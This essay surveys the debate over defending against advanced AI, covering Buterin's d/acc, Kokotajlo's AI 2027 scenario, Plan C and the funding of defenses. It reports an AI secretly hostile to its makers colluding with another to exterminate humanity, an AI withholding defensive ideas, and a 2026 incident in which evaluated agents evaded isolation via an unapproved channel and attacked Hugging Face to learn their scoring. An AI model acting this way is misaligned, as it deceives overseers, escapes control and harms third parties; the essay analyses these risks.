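Joy feared the new technologies because, unlike nuclear weapons, they needed no rare materials or large facilities. The largest AI systems of the 2020s are more like nuclear weapons in this respect, because training them takes huge numbers of specialized chips that only a few companies can make. Kurzweil's argument that a ban would drive work underground is therefore weaker for AI than for biotechnology, at least while the strongest systems need so much hardware. This makes AI one of the easier technologies to pause,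 although it may be the most dangerous.

It is harder to say whether three international bodies should have so much power. Buterin had complained about plans that trust a few people to save the world. His design limits the bodies' power, because they can stop everyone's hardware or nobody's, and they gain no AI of their own. But a body that can shut down much of the world economy could threaten to do so to get other things it wants.

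Buterin compared his idea with a plan by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which the United States would race to a decisive lead and then force China to accept limits. Buterin thought Aschenbrenner's plan could combine the dangers of a race with those of central control. He also thought any limits should apply equally to everyone.

### Could people fight off a superintelligence?

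In April 2025, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the writer Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the near future. In its darker ending, OpenBrain, a leading American company, trusts an AI that is secretly hostile. The AI combines with its Chinese counterpart to form "Consensus-1", which in 2030 quietly infects most of humanity with engineered diseases and then triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones kill the survivors.

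Buterin replied in July 2025. He set aside the question of how soon superintelligence would arrive and argued that, in the story, the leading AI gains extraordinary powers while everyone else's defenses stay roughly the same. But scientists in the story also cure cancer and aging by 2029, and he thought people with such technology would be harder to kill than the story assumes.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, reposted the essay and answered it point by point. Buterin had considered three ways in which an AI might attack:

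- **Disease.** Buterin estimated that cleaner air could cut transmission fourfold, instant warnings to infected people threefold and stronger immunity by another factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these reduce it 18-fold. He gave a range of 10 to 20 and said this would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. That is true only near the top of his range. With 12 to 18 new infections per case, measles would still spread after a tenfold reduction.
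- **Hacking.** A superintelligent program that finds flaws would at first help attackers. But once everyone had such programs, developers could find the flaws before releasing their software. Buterin argued that if millions of superintelligent AIs could not write secure code, they would be much less powerful than the story assumed.
- **Persuasion.** People could use an AI of their own, loyal to them and running on their own devices, to check what a more powerful AI told them. Buterin thought it might be enough to give such tools to politicians, officials and programmers in key positions.

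He didn't promise that his defenses would stop every attack. Those against disease, for example, would not stop tiny killer drones. But he argued that an AI already in a powerful position might not risk an attack that was likely to fail even partly.

Kokotajlo agreed that real events would probably be messier than his story, and that there would be more time for defenses if superintelligence came later. He also agreed that opposition to open-source AI was becoming riskier and that building a single dominant AI was not the only way forward. But he thought stopping a quick extermination would not win the war. France might protect its power grid from hackers and still lose to an army of robots built by the world's two largest economies.

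Kokotajlo also doubted that people could always choose defense over policing. Buterin preferred to "armor the sheep" instead of hunting the wolves. Kokotajlo pointed out that society deals with murder by catching murderers, because nobody can give everyone armor that always works. He thought the best strategy for superintelligence was to make sure the most powerful AIs were trustworthy.

### Who would build the defenses?

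Buterin and Kokotajlo disagreed mainly about where the defenses would come from. Buterin assumed that the world's second-strongest AI could install sensors and filters while the strongest planned its attack. Kokotajlo replied that the other strong AIs might also be hostile, or might no longer exist because OpenBrain had bought or outcompeted their makers. A hostile AI could then fund many impressive defensive projects and neglect only the ones that would stop it.

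Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, made the same point in the discussion. He added that hundreds of AI companies might not help, because they would train their AIs with similar methods on similar data, and the AIs might turn out alike. He also thought a superintelligence would probably find a better attack than any people could think of and prepare for.

Tom Davidson, another researcher, thought withholding defenses would be risky for the AI. Worried employees could ask it for the 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for a separate list. If the experts found a very good idea that the AI had left out, the employees would have evidence that it was hiding ideas and could train it to stop.

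Kokotajlo answered with an analogy to OpenAI. Experts could easily list reforms that would stop its leaders from gaining too much power, he argued, and the company has probably not adopted the best of them, but hardly anyone treats this as proof of bad intentions. Lukas Finnveden, who also works on AI risk, objected that a company has far more power over its own AI than a few critics have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo conceded that the situation would be different if everyone at the company distrusted the AI. He had been imagining leaders who trusted it and a few junior employees who did not.

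That exchange narrowed the dispute. An AI that withholds defenses is a serious danger when the people in charge have already decided to trust it, but much less of one when they test it with suspicion. Davidson's test works only while human experts can recognize good ideas, so companies would have to run it before their AIs were far ahead of people.

They also disagreed about how large a lead would be decisive. Kokotajlo feared that trustworthy AIs six months behind a hostile one would lose, and that making an AI trustworthy would delay a company by more than three months. Davidson thought six months mattered little because building factories and other equipment takes years. Each seems right about different attacks, since an AI could use a better hacking or persuasion method immediately but would need time to build an army.

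Davidson also suggested a hostile AI might betray the others in return for a reward from people, who have courts and laws to make their promises believable. Finnveden doubted people would offer enough. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, thought people could neither check nor enforce a bargain with something so much cleverer than themselves.

Yudkowsky, who said he had not read Buterin's argument, thought people rarely build defenses before a disaster and often neglect them even after one. AI systems had apparently been drawing some users into delusions, and he asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk those users out of them. The record since 2001 largely supports him. Buterin's best reply is that d/acc exists to change this habit, but he would need to change it within a few years.

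Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own version of the story, showing who builds each defense and when. This was a fair request, because Buterin shows that a world full of good defenses would be hard to conquer but doesn't explain how the world would get those defenses while the most powerful company and government trust a hostile AI.

### When understanding is the danger

In February 2026, Nielsen argued that making AI systems safe is not enough to protect people, because deep understanding is dual-use. A scientist who learns how a virus enters human cells can use that knowledge to block the virus or to design a worse one. Even an AI that never turns against people may reveal the "recipes for ruin" that Nielsen warned about in 2023 if it greatly deepens human understanding of the world.

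Developers can train an AI to refuse dangerous requests, but that doesn't stop people from misusing a discovery once it is published. An AI could keep some discoveries secret, but then it or its owner would decide what humanity was allowed to know. Buterin would presumably dislike that as much as he dislikes the Culture's Minds.

Nielsen's argument is a problem for everyone in the dispute. Kokotajlo wants the strongest AIs to be trustworthy, but a trustworthy AI could still help an honest scientist discover something terrible. Buterin wants faster research on defenses, but that research will also deepen the understanding that could lead to such discoveries. The argument doesn't prove that such recipes exist, and in many fields new understanding may help defenders more. But it does mean that solving the problem of hostile AI would still leave the one Joy raised in 2000.

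### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

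The incident resembles instrumental convergence because the agents took a harmful step in pursuit of an ordinary goal, though they were not trying to take over the world. The company they attacked had no part in setting that goal. The incident is also a warning about sandboxing, since Buterin relies on isolation to contain attackers and these agents got around theirs.

METR's findings also bear on Demski's worry that similar AIs would work together, since hundreds of agents did so without permission. But the agents all came from one company and were doing the same kind of test, so their cooperation is only weak evidence that AIs from rival companies would unite against people. It doesn't show that AIs would secretly hold back defenses. People also discovered the attack and reconstructed much of what happened, which mildly supports Davidson's view that an AI can't easily hide what it is doing,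 though a superintelligent AI might be far more careful.

### The dispute over "Plan C"

Buterin wrote in July 2025 that slowing down superintelligence was "still good", because a civilization with ten years to prepare would be safer than one with three. He thought a treaty on the most advanced hardware was probably the least intrusive way to do it, provided militaries were not exempt. He still supported a slowdown in late 2026, when he argued with Alexander about what to do if other companies refused to stop.

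Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and whose writing Buterin had admired since his teens, had criticized a strategy he called SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his definition in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. SURA would require companies that take the danger seriously to stop, their employees to quit, and worried countries to restrict AI, even if they expected everyone else to carry on.

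Alexander preferred a worldwide pause, which he called Plan A. But he thought it would probably not happen, and he didn't want to ruin the fallback, Plan C. Buterin summarized Plan C in four steps:

1. Companies that care about safety race to get as far ahead of the others as possible.
2. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree to pause among themselves.
3. They put all their effort into making one AI safe.
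4. They release it at the last possible moment before less careful companies catch up.

The disagreement is partly about probabilities. Let *p* be the chance of a worldwide pause, *a* the chance that things go well with one, and *c* the chance that they go well without one. The overall chance of a good outcome is

*P = p × a + (1 − p) × c*

As an invented example, suppose *p* is 10 percent and *a* is 90 percent. A campaign for SURA alarms the public, which raises *p* to 15 percent, but it also leads careful people to leave the leading companies, which lowers *c* by a tenth.

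| Chance that Plan C works | Good outcome without the campaign | Good outcome with it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54% | 52% |
| 20% | 27% | 29% |

The campaign does harm if Plan C is fairly promising and helps if it is not. Mowshowitz thought Alexander was right to keep a fallback in mind but disputed the assumption that quitting must hurt Plan C. He expected reasonable versions of SURA to help even that plan, though he wasn't sure. If he is right, the campaign helps whether or not Plan C is fairly promising.

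Buterin's main objection was moral. He reminded Alexander of an essay in which Alexander had praised "asymmetric" weapons, which are stronger in the hands of good people. Logical argument is one, because it works better for people who are right, while violence works equally well for everyone. Buterin thought Plan C relied on a symmetric weapon, since a reckless company can race just as well as a careful one. He preferred to behave in a way that would make the world better if everyone did the same.

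That test is useful here because almost every AI company considers itself one of the careful ones. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), Buterin warned that if several laboratories adopted Plan C, each would see the others' progress as a threat, and the plan would become an ordinary race. He also thought the winners would have no binding obligation to share the benefits with the rest of the world.

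Alexander thought this misrepresented him. In a reply quoted in Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), he repeated that his first choice was a worldwide pause and his second was a pause among careful companies. But if both failed, he didn't think the better side should surrender. He opposed war, for example, but would not ask Ukraine to stop fighting or a country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs.

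Pace thought other comparisons were closer. He imagined drug cartels preparing to overthrow Mexico's government while a militia prepared to overthrow it first, promising to restore democracy afterward. A government that stopped the cartels would not reward the militia. The two sets of comparisons differ mainly in whom the weapon threatens. Ukraine's army threatens its invaders, but an AI that its makers can't control threatens everyone, including its makers. Alexander's comparisons work if a careful company would probably keep control of its AI, and Pace's work better if it probably would not.

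Companies also have options between racing and giving up. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposed that a company stop work on more powerful AI, move its staff to safety and products, and resume if the others didn't follow. This would use up some of the company's lead but would not end Plan C. It would also test whether rivals are willing to stop, which neither side can find out by arguing. However, a company that resumed too readily would give its rivals little reason to take the pause seriously.

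EconoTimes reports that Buterin proposed alternatives, such as spreading defensive AI tools widely and dividing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, among several jurisdictions so that no organization held all of them. *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that he wanted oversight across borders, and that he defended laboratories in China and elsewhere that publish their weights. He thought open weights could reduce the advantage of closed companies and give more people access to defenses.

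These proposals partly conflict. Once a model's weights are public, nobody can divide them up, or recall them if the model proves dangerous. The soft pause could still limit the model's use, but only if it needed industrial hardware.

The two men's views on open weights were closer than their quarrel suggests. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Alexander called himself neutral and saw no need for an immediate ban. He estimated that the best closed models were about six months ahead of open ones, which he thought would give their makers time to warn people and prepare. Six months could be enough to repair important software, but probably not to test and distribute a new vaccine.

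### Kurzweil since 2024

Kurzweil has changed his mind much less. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he kept his old forecasts that AI would reach human level by 2029 and that people would merge with it by 2045, greatly multiplying their intelligence. He expected tiny robots in the bloodstream to connect people's brains to computers during the 2030s.

He took hostile AI more seriously as a technical problem than he had in 2005. The book distinguishes people who misuse AI from AI that pursues the wrong goals, and describes research on preventing the latter, such as having AIs debate each other in front of a human judge. He was cautiously optimistic that this research would succeed. He also supported the Asilomar AI Principles, voluntary guidelines he had helped develop in 2017.

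In 2023 Ray Kurzweil declined to sign an open letter that asked laboratories to pause work on AI more powerful than GPT-4. He considered this criterion too vague and thought that anyone who paused might fall far behind those who did not. He preferred measures tailored to particular dangers, so that useful research in medicine and other fields could continue. He had made nearly the same argument to Bill Joy about nanotechnology. In October 2025 he was still giving optimistic forecasts about merging with AI in a lecture at MIT.

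Kurzweil and Buterin both hope people will merge with AI, but they disagree about whether people need extra time to do so. Kurzweil's own dates suggest that they do. He expects AI to match people in 2029, before the arrival of the robots meant to connect brains to computers, and to keep improving quickly after that. For the years in between, he relies on safety research, guidelines and good institutions, and offers no way to slow AI development if they fail.

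## Who pays for defenses and gets them deployed

Kurzweil assumed that a frightening enough threat would lead people to build defenses. From 2001 to 2022, they usually did so only after the damage was done. Buterin never relied on this assumption, because he thought people had to choose protective technologies deliberately. But someone still has to pay for those technologies, and Buterin told 80,000 Hours that one of the two main objections to d/acc was "how to actually fund it".

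### Safety that customers pay for and safety they don't

Suppose a restaurant owner could run an air filter for $1,000 a year. It would save the owner $300 in sick days and everyone else $4,000 in illness. Together they would gain $3,300, but the owner would lose $700 and so doesn't buy it. The owner can't easily charge customers for the clean air, because they can't see it and rarely know where they caught a cold. Some of the benefit also goes to people whom customers would have infected later, who may never visit the restaurant.

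The same gap exists for any protection with shared benefits. It is worth having if the benefits to everyone together exceed the cost, but a person acting alone buys it only if their own benefit exceeds the cost. Free software and published vaccine recipes are extreme cases because anyone can use them without paying.

Nielsen (2026) explains in *Which Future?* that markets supply safety well when customers suffer the harm quickly and can see what caused it. After several Comets, the first commercial jet airliners, broke apart in flight in the 1950s, the manufacturer strengthened the cabin. Airline deaths per passenger have fallen by a factor of about 50 in the last 50 years. When Nielsen asked a senior safety official at a major airline what single change he would make, the official chose rear-facing seats, which would be very slightly safer but which passengers hate.

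Markets do much worse when the harm takes decades to appear, as with asbestos, or falls on other people, as with air pollution. Nielsen expects many of the dangers from advanced AI to be of this kind. A company loses customers if its chatbot insults them, but it may lose none if a stranger uses a discovery made with its AI to build a weapon.

Fire also spreads to other people's property, yet rich countries defend against it thoroughly. Nielsen reports that the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety as of 2014, or over $900 per person. His source is a study of the total cost of fire, so the figure probably includes damage as well as prevention. The money goes into measures such as safer materials, alarms and meeting the fire code, and Nielsen points out that nobody tries to solve the problem by inventing a safe match.

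Fire protection is the best precedent for d/acc, because it shows that a society can pay for general defenses year after year. But it differs from defense against an engineered plague in two ways. Fires happen all the time, so insurers know what they cost and voters remember why the rules exist. The fire code is also law, so a landlord who thinks sprinklers are a waste of money still has to install them.

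### What Balvi has paid for

The money for Balvi, the biodefense fund, came from Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency. Someone gave Buterin a large quantity of it in 2021, and he passed much of it to CryptoRelief, a group led by the entrepreneur Sandeep Nailwal that was raising money for India's Covid emergency. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that he had expected the group to get at most $25 million for the coins before the price collapsed. It got $470 million and spent more than half in India.

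CryptoRelief then sent $100 million back to Buterin. He said Balvi would use the money for riskier projects around the world, in a statement reproduced in *Vitalik creates USD100m org to fund covid science and relief*. A year later CryptoRelief provided another $90 million for research he chose, according to Blockworks' *Buterin, Nailwal double down on funding Covid-19 research*.

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
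|---|---|---|
| RaDVaC | $2.5 million | Open-source vaccines |
| A patient-led Long Covid research group | $3 million | Research on lasting symptoms, including $2 million for biomedical studies |
| University of Maryland | $9.4 million | Germicidal ultraviolet light |
| University of California San Diego | $15 million | A new institute for airborne disease |

BlockTempo (2022) reported that the two smaller grants were part of a first round of more than $6.5 million. UC San Diego announced the largest grant. According to The Defiant's *Vitalik and CryptoRelief Mobilize $100M To Combat Future Pandemics*, CryptoRelief has a looser version of Balvi's open-source rule and asks projects to publish as much of their research as is viable. Nailwal was "very happy" with the early results but said the projects needed more money to finish.

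The Maryland grant is the most interesting because much of it was for getting a technology into use. Maryland Today's *Record-breaking $9.4M Crypto Gift to Fund Study of Air Disinfection* lists five projects. One would train and certify people to install the lamps, and another would study what the public thinks of them, partly by working with Black barbershops and hair salons. Two more would improve the lamps' design and test them in a local restaurant chain. The fifth would add ultraviolet light to a trial of how flu spreads, part of a study that received $15 million from the US National Institutes of Health.

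That trial shows how slowly funding produces evidence. *Evaluating modes of influenza transmission (EMIT-2)* (Lai, Sobhani and colleagues, 2026) describes putting people with flu in a hotel room with healthy volunteers for several hours at a time, where they played cards, danced and passed a marker pen around. In 2023 the flu season ended before the quarantine began. In the next attempt, the only sick volunteer turned out to have a different virus. In the end, the researchers could use only five of the 505 people who offered to be the infected participants.

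None of the 11 healthy volunteers exposed to the infected guests caught flu. The trial compared volunteers who used face shields and hand cleaning with volunteers who had no protection, but it could not show whether these measures helped because nobody in either group fell ill. Eleven people are also too few to show that the room was safe. If each had a 24 percent chance of infection, all 11 would avoid it about one time in 20. Lai and colleagues suspect that the infected guests coughed too little, that the older volunteers had some immunity, and that fans mixed the air so well that nobody breathed in a concentrated dose. They concluded that future trials would need several flu seasons.

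### How the money compares with government spending

The two transfers to Buterin's projects total $190 million, about what fire cost Americans every five and a half hours in 2014. US government programs involve much larger sums. Project BioShield had $5.6 billion over ten years, and the government committed roughly $18 billion to its Covid vaccine program in 2020. For fiscal year 2025, the White House requested about $13 billion for the cybersecurity of civilian agencies.

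Other philanthropists give on a similar scale to Balvi. Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* lists $3.43 million for SecureBio's project to monitor pathogens and $754,525 for a far-UVC study at the University of Pretoria. In January 2026, Buterin pledged about $43 million more for open and verifiable software and hardware, according to ForkLog.

A small fund can do a lot of good if it pays for early work that governments ignore. Balvi's grants were large for their fields, and a good result could persuade a health agency to spend a hundred times as much. But a fund this size can't pay for filters in the world's schools. Balvi also doesn't show that d/acc can raise money reliably, since most of its money came from one lucky sale. If the coins had fallen by 90 percent before the sale, as Buterin thought they might, CryptoRelief would have had $47 million for all its work.

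### Quadratic funding and deep funding

Buterin wants a way of paying for public goods that doesn't depend on one rich donor or a government committee. Quadratic funding, which he developed with Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl, tops up small donations from a shared pool. A project receives

*F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²*

where *c₁* to *cₙ* are the individual donations. If one person gives $100, the project gets $100 and nothing from the pool. If 100 people give $1 each, it gets $10,000, of which $9,900 comes from the pool.

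The squares and roots fix the restaurant owner's problem. If *S* is the sum inside the brackets, one more dollar from donor *i* raises the project's funding by *S/√cᵢ* dollars, so the donor gains by giving until another dollar of funding brings them only *√cᵢ/S* dollars of benefit. These fractions add up to 1 across all the donors. The donors therefore stop giving when another dollar of funding would bring them a combined one dollar of benefit, which is where a well-run project should stop growing.

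The result holds only if the pool is big enough and every donor is a separate person acting alone. Someone who splits $100 among 100 fake accounts also collects $9,900. Zero-knowledge proofs of identity could make that harder, but they can't stop 100 real people from agreeing to support each other's projects.

Buterin also accepts that quadratic funding turns into a popularity contest. Projects have to campaign, and apps that people see every day get more money than the obscure code those apps depend on. Under a rival method, a small group of experts rewards projects that have already proved useful, but this favors people who are friends with the experts.

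His newer method, deep funding, asks easier questions. People are bad at judging what something is worth to humanity. In one well-known study, they offered about $80 to save birds, whether the number of birds was 2,000 or 200,000. Deep funding works like this:

1. Jurors compare two projects at a time and say which contributed more to a third project, and by how much.
2. Each juror gets only a small random sample of the comparisons, so there is time to think about each one.
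3. Anyone can enter an AI model that estimates all the remaining answers.
4. The system combines the models, giving them whatever weights best match the jurors' answers, and divides the money accordingly.

Suppose the system awards $100,000 to a program for spotting new viruses in sewage. If half the credit belongs to earlier work, and 60 percent of that half belongs to a free software library, the library's maintainer gets $30,000 without campaigning. The AI models are necessary because 1,000 projects can form almost 500,000 pairs, far more than any jury could compare.

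This is a clever answer to the problem of neglected maintainers, but Buterin presented no results when he introduced it. It also only divides money that someone has already provided. And it gives credit for past usefulness, which works better for software than for defenses against something that has never happened. Nothing yet depends on a spare vaccine factory, for example, so the factory would get little credit on a map of dependencies.

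### Companies, and liability for the owners of hacked equipment

Some defenses can make a profit. Entrepreneur First, a startup incubator cofounded by Matt Clifford, started a program for "def/acc" companies after Buterin's first essay. According to 80,000 Hours, founders receive living expenses for 12 weeks while they look for a partner and an idea. In exchange, the incubator gets an option to invest $250,000 in the company. It spends another 12 weeks helping the founders prepare to raise money.

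The program suits products with an obvious buyer, such as a tool that finds flaws in a bank's software, but it doesn't help the restaurant's customers. Investors may also prefer a company to keep its designs secret, but Buterin thinks secrecy in medicine has damaged public trust. He says several of Balvi's grantees have built successful businesses on open-source work, though he accepts that some important projects will always need outside support.

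Liability could create buyers for defenses that now have none. Buterin suggested that if an AI takes over equipment, for example by hacking it, and uses it to do something catastrophic, the equipment's owner should have to pay. Suppose that better security costs a laboratory $50,000 and lowers the chance of $20 million in damage to other people from 2 percent to 1 percent, which prevents $200,000 of expected damage. The laboratory has little reason to buy it without liability, which would make it well worth the price. Insurers would also have a reason to check the laboratory's security, and such checks could lead many owners to give neglected patches higher priority.

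The rule is weak because catastrophes are rare. If a company worth $10 million has a one in 100,000 chance each year of having its machines used in one, its expected loss is at most $100 a year, however many people the attack would kill. That would not pay for an hour of a security engineer's time. The rule would work much better if owners were also liable for ordinary attacks launched from their machines, because those attacks are common enough for insurers to price.

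It could also be unfair. If the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had used its computers for something catastrophic, Hugging Face would have been liable even though it was the victim. A court could excuse owners who had taken reasonable care, but someone would have to define that standard, and small hospitals and volunteers would struggle to prove they had met it. Buterin himself warned against imposing liability everywhere, because people with little money also need to be able to try things without fear of lawsuits.

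### How d/acc does against the older position's weaknesses

D/acc deals better with poor incentives than with the other five weaknesses in the record to 2022. Kurzweil and More hardly discussed who would pay for protection that mostly helps other people. Buterin treats this as a central problem and offers several partial solutions. The voluntary ones are tiny so far. Only liability could reach every company, and courts and legislatures would have to impose it.

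He also reduces the risk that defenders will end up supplying attackers, because he prefers tools that are of little use for attack, such as air filters. Some open vaccine research and AI that finds software flaws are exceptions.

The delay between inventing a defense and protecting most people is a harder test. An air filter protects nobody until someone installs it, and apart from projects like Maryland's training scheme, Buterin's program offers much more to inventors than to installers. The ongoing move to post-quantum cryptography shows the problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, reports that eight large companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, joined the US government in urging everyone to switch quickly. A few of those companies can update billions of phones and browsers themselves, but everyone else has only been urged to switch. The quickest way to deploy a defense on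 the internet is often through the central companies that Buterin would like people to depend on less.

Defenses also decay, but grants usually pay for something new, and few donors are excited by replacing old filters. Buterin's best answer, in his 2025 essay, is that the tools people need to survive are often the ones that help them thrive. Solar panels and batteries, for example, can lower electricity bills even if the grid never fails. Zero-knowledge proofs of identity could spare people in poorer countries from repeatedly solving CAPTCHAs. People maintain what they use every day. This doesn't help maintain a stockpile of smallpox vaccine, which has no everyday use, but it is a good reason to favor general defenses over stockpiles where there is a choice.

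d/acc aims to build defenses before a disaster, but its results fall short of that aim. Balvi began as a response to Covid, though it spends some of its money on future diseases. Even after a pandemic that killed millions, support for cleaner air and better vaccines was so weak that Buterin joked it might be up to "crypto dog people" to finish the job. If support was that weak, Kurzweil's expectation of an intense response fails even for a threat that has already arrived once.

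The last weakness, relying on success against mild threats, remains. The disease in Buterin's imaginary pandemic of 2042 might have been five times worse than Covid, but nobody has shown that his combination of filters, testers and voluntary masks can stop even ordinary flu in a city. The hotel trial suggests that finding out could take a long time. Computer security is easier to test, because researchers can attack a copy of a system without hurting anyone.

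### Should anyone have to take part?

Buterin hopes to build public health into infrastructure so nobody needs to impose mandates. One objection is that people who gain little from a defense will adopt it late or never. In the earlier example with cleaner air and masks, the outbreak stopped at 60 percent participation but not at 50 percent.

His favorite precedent supports the objection. The Defiant quotes him as saying that clean air can stop airborne diseases "the same way that we stopped cholera" with clean water. In London, a public authority built the sewers with public money after Parliament gave it the power. Letting each household decide whether to join could not have solved the problem. The city's last major cholera epidemic, in 1866, was concentrated in the East End, where the new system was not yet finished.

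The best argument against relying on a central authority to protect everyone is that its mistakes can also affect everyone, as happened during Covid. In February 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent out faulty test kits, and for weeks federal rules kept many other laboratories from using their own tests. As a result, much of the country could not track the epidemic. Buterin also argues that badly designed mandates may have made things worse.

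Most of these failures came from one body controlling what others could do, or from rules about how people behaved. A ventilation standard for new schools, by contrast, applies to a few thousand builders and owners, an inspector can check it without watching anyone, and states can try different versions. To protect people who would never buy a filter, d/acc probably needs rules like this and government funding for poorer buildings. Buterin could accept such rules without giving up much, because they give no one new power over ordinary people's lives.

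How much compulsion a defense needs also depends on how it fails. Clean air helps roughly in proportion to how many buildings have it, so voluntary adoption is a worthwhile start. Screening orders for synthetic DNA is only as effective as the least careful supplier's checks. In 2023 Buterin noted that someone could design a genetic sequence and have a laboratory ship it to them within five days. If 95 of 100 suppliers check their orders for dangerous sequences, an attacker can order from one of the other five.

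Nielsen hopes encryption can let suppliers screen orders without revealing their customers' work to anyone. That would address much of Buterin's worry about surveillance, but it would not make the last five suppliers use it. A law could make them, and because it would apply to a small industry instead of billions of people, it would be much less likely to cause the kind of backlash that followed the Covid mandates.
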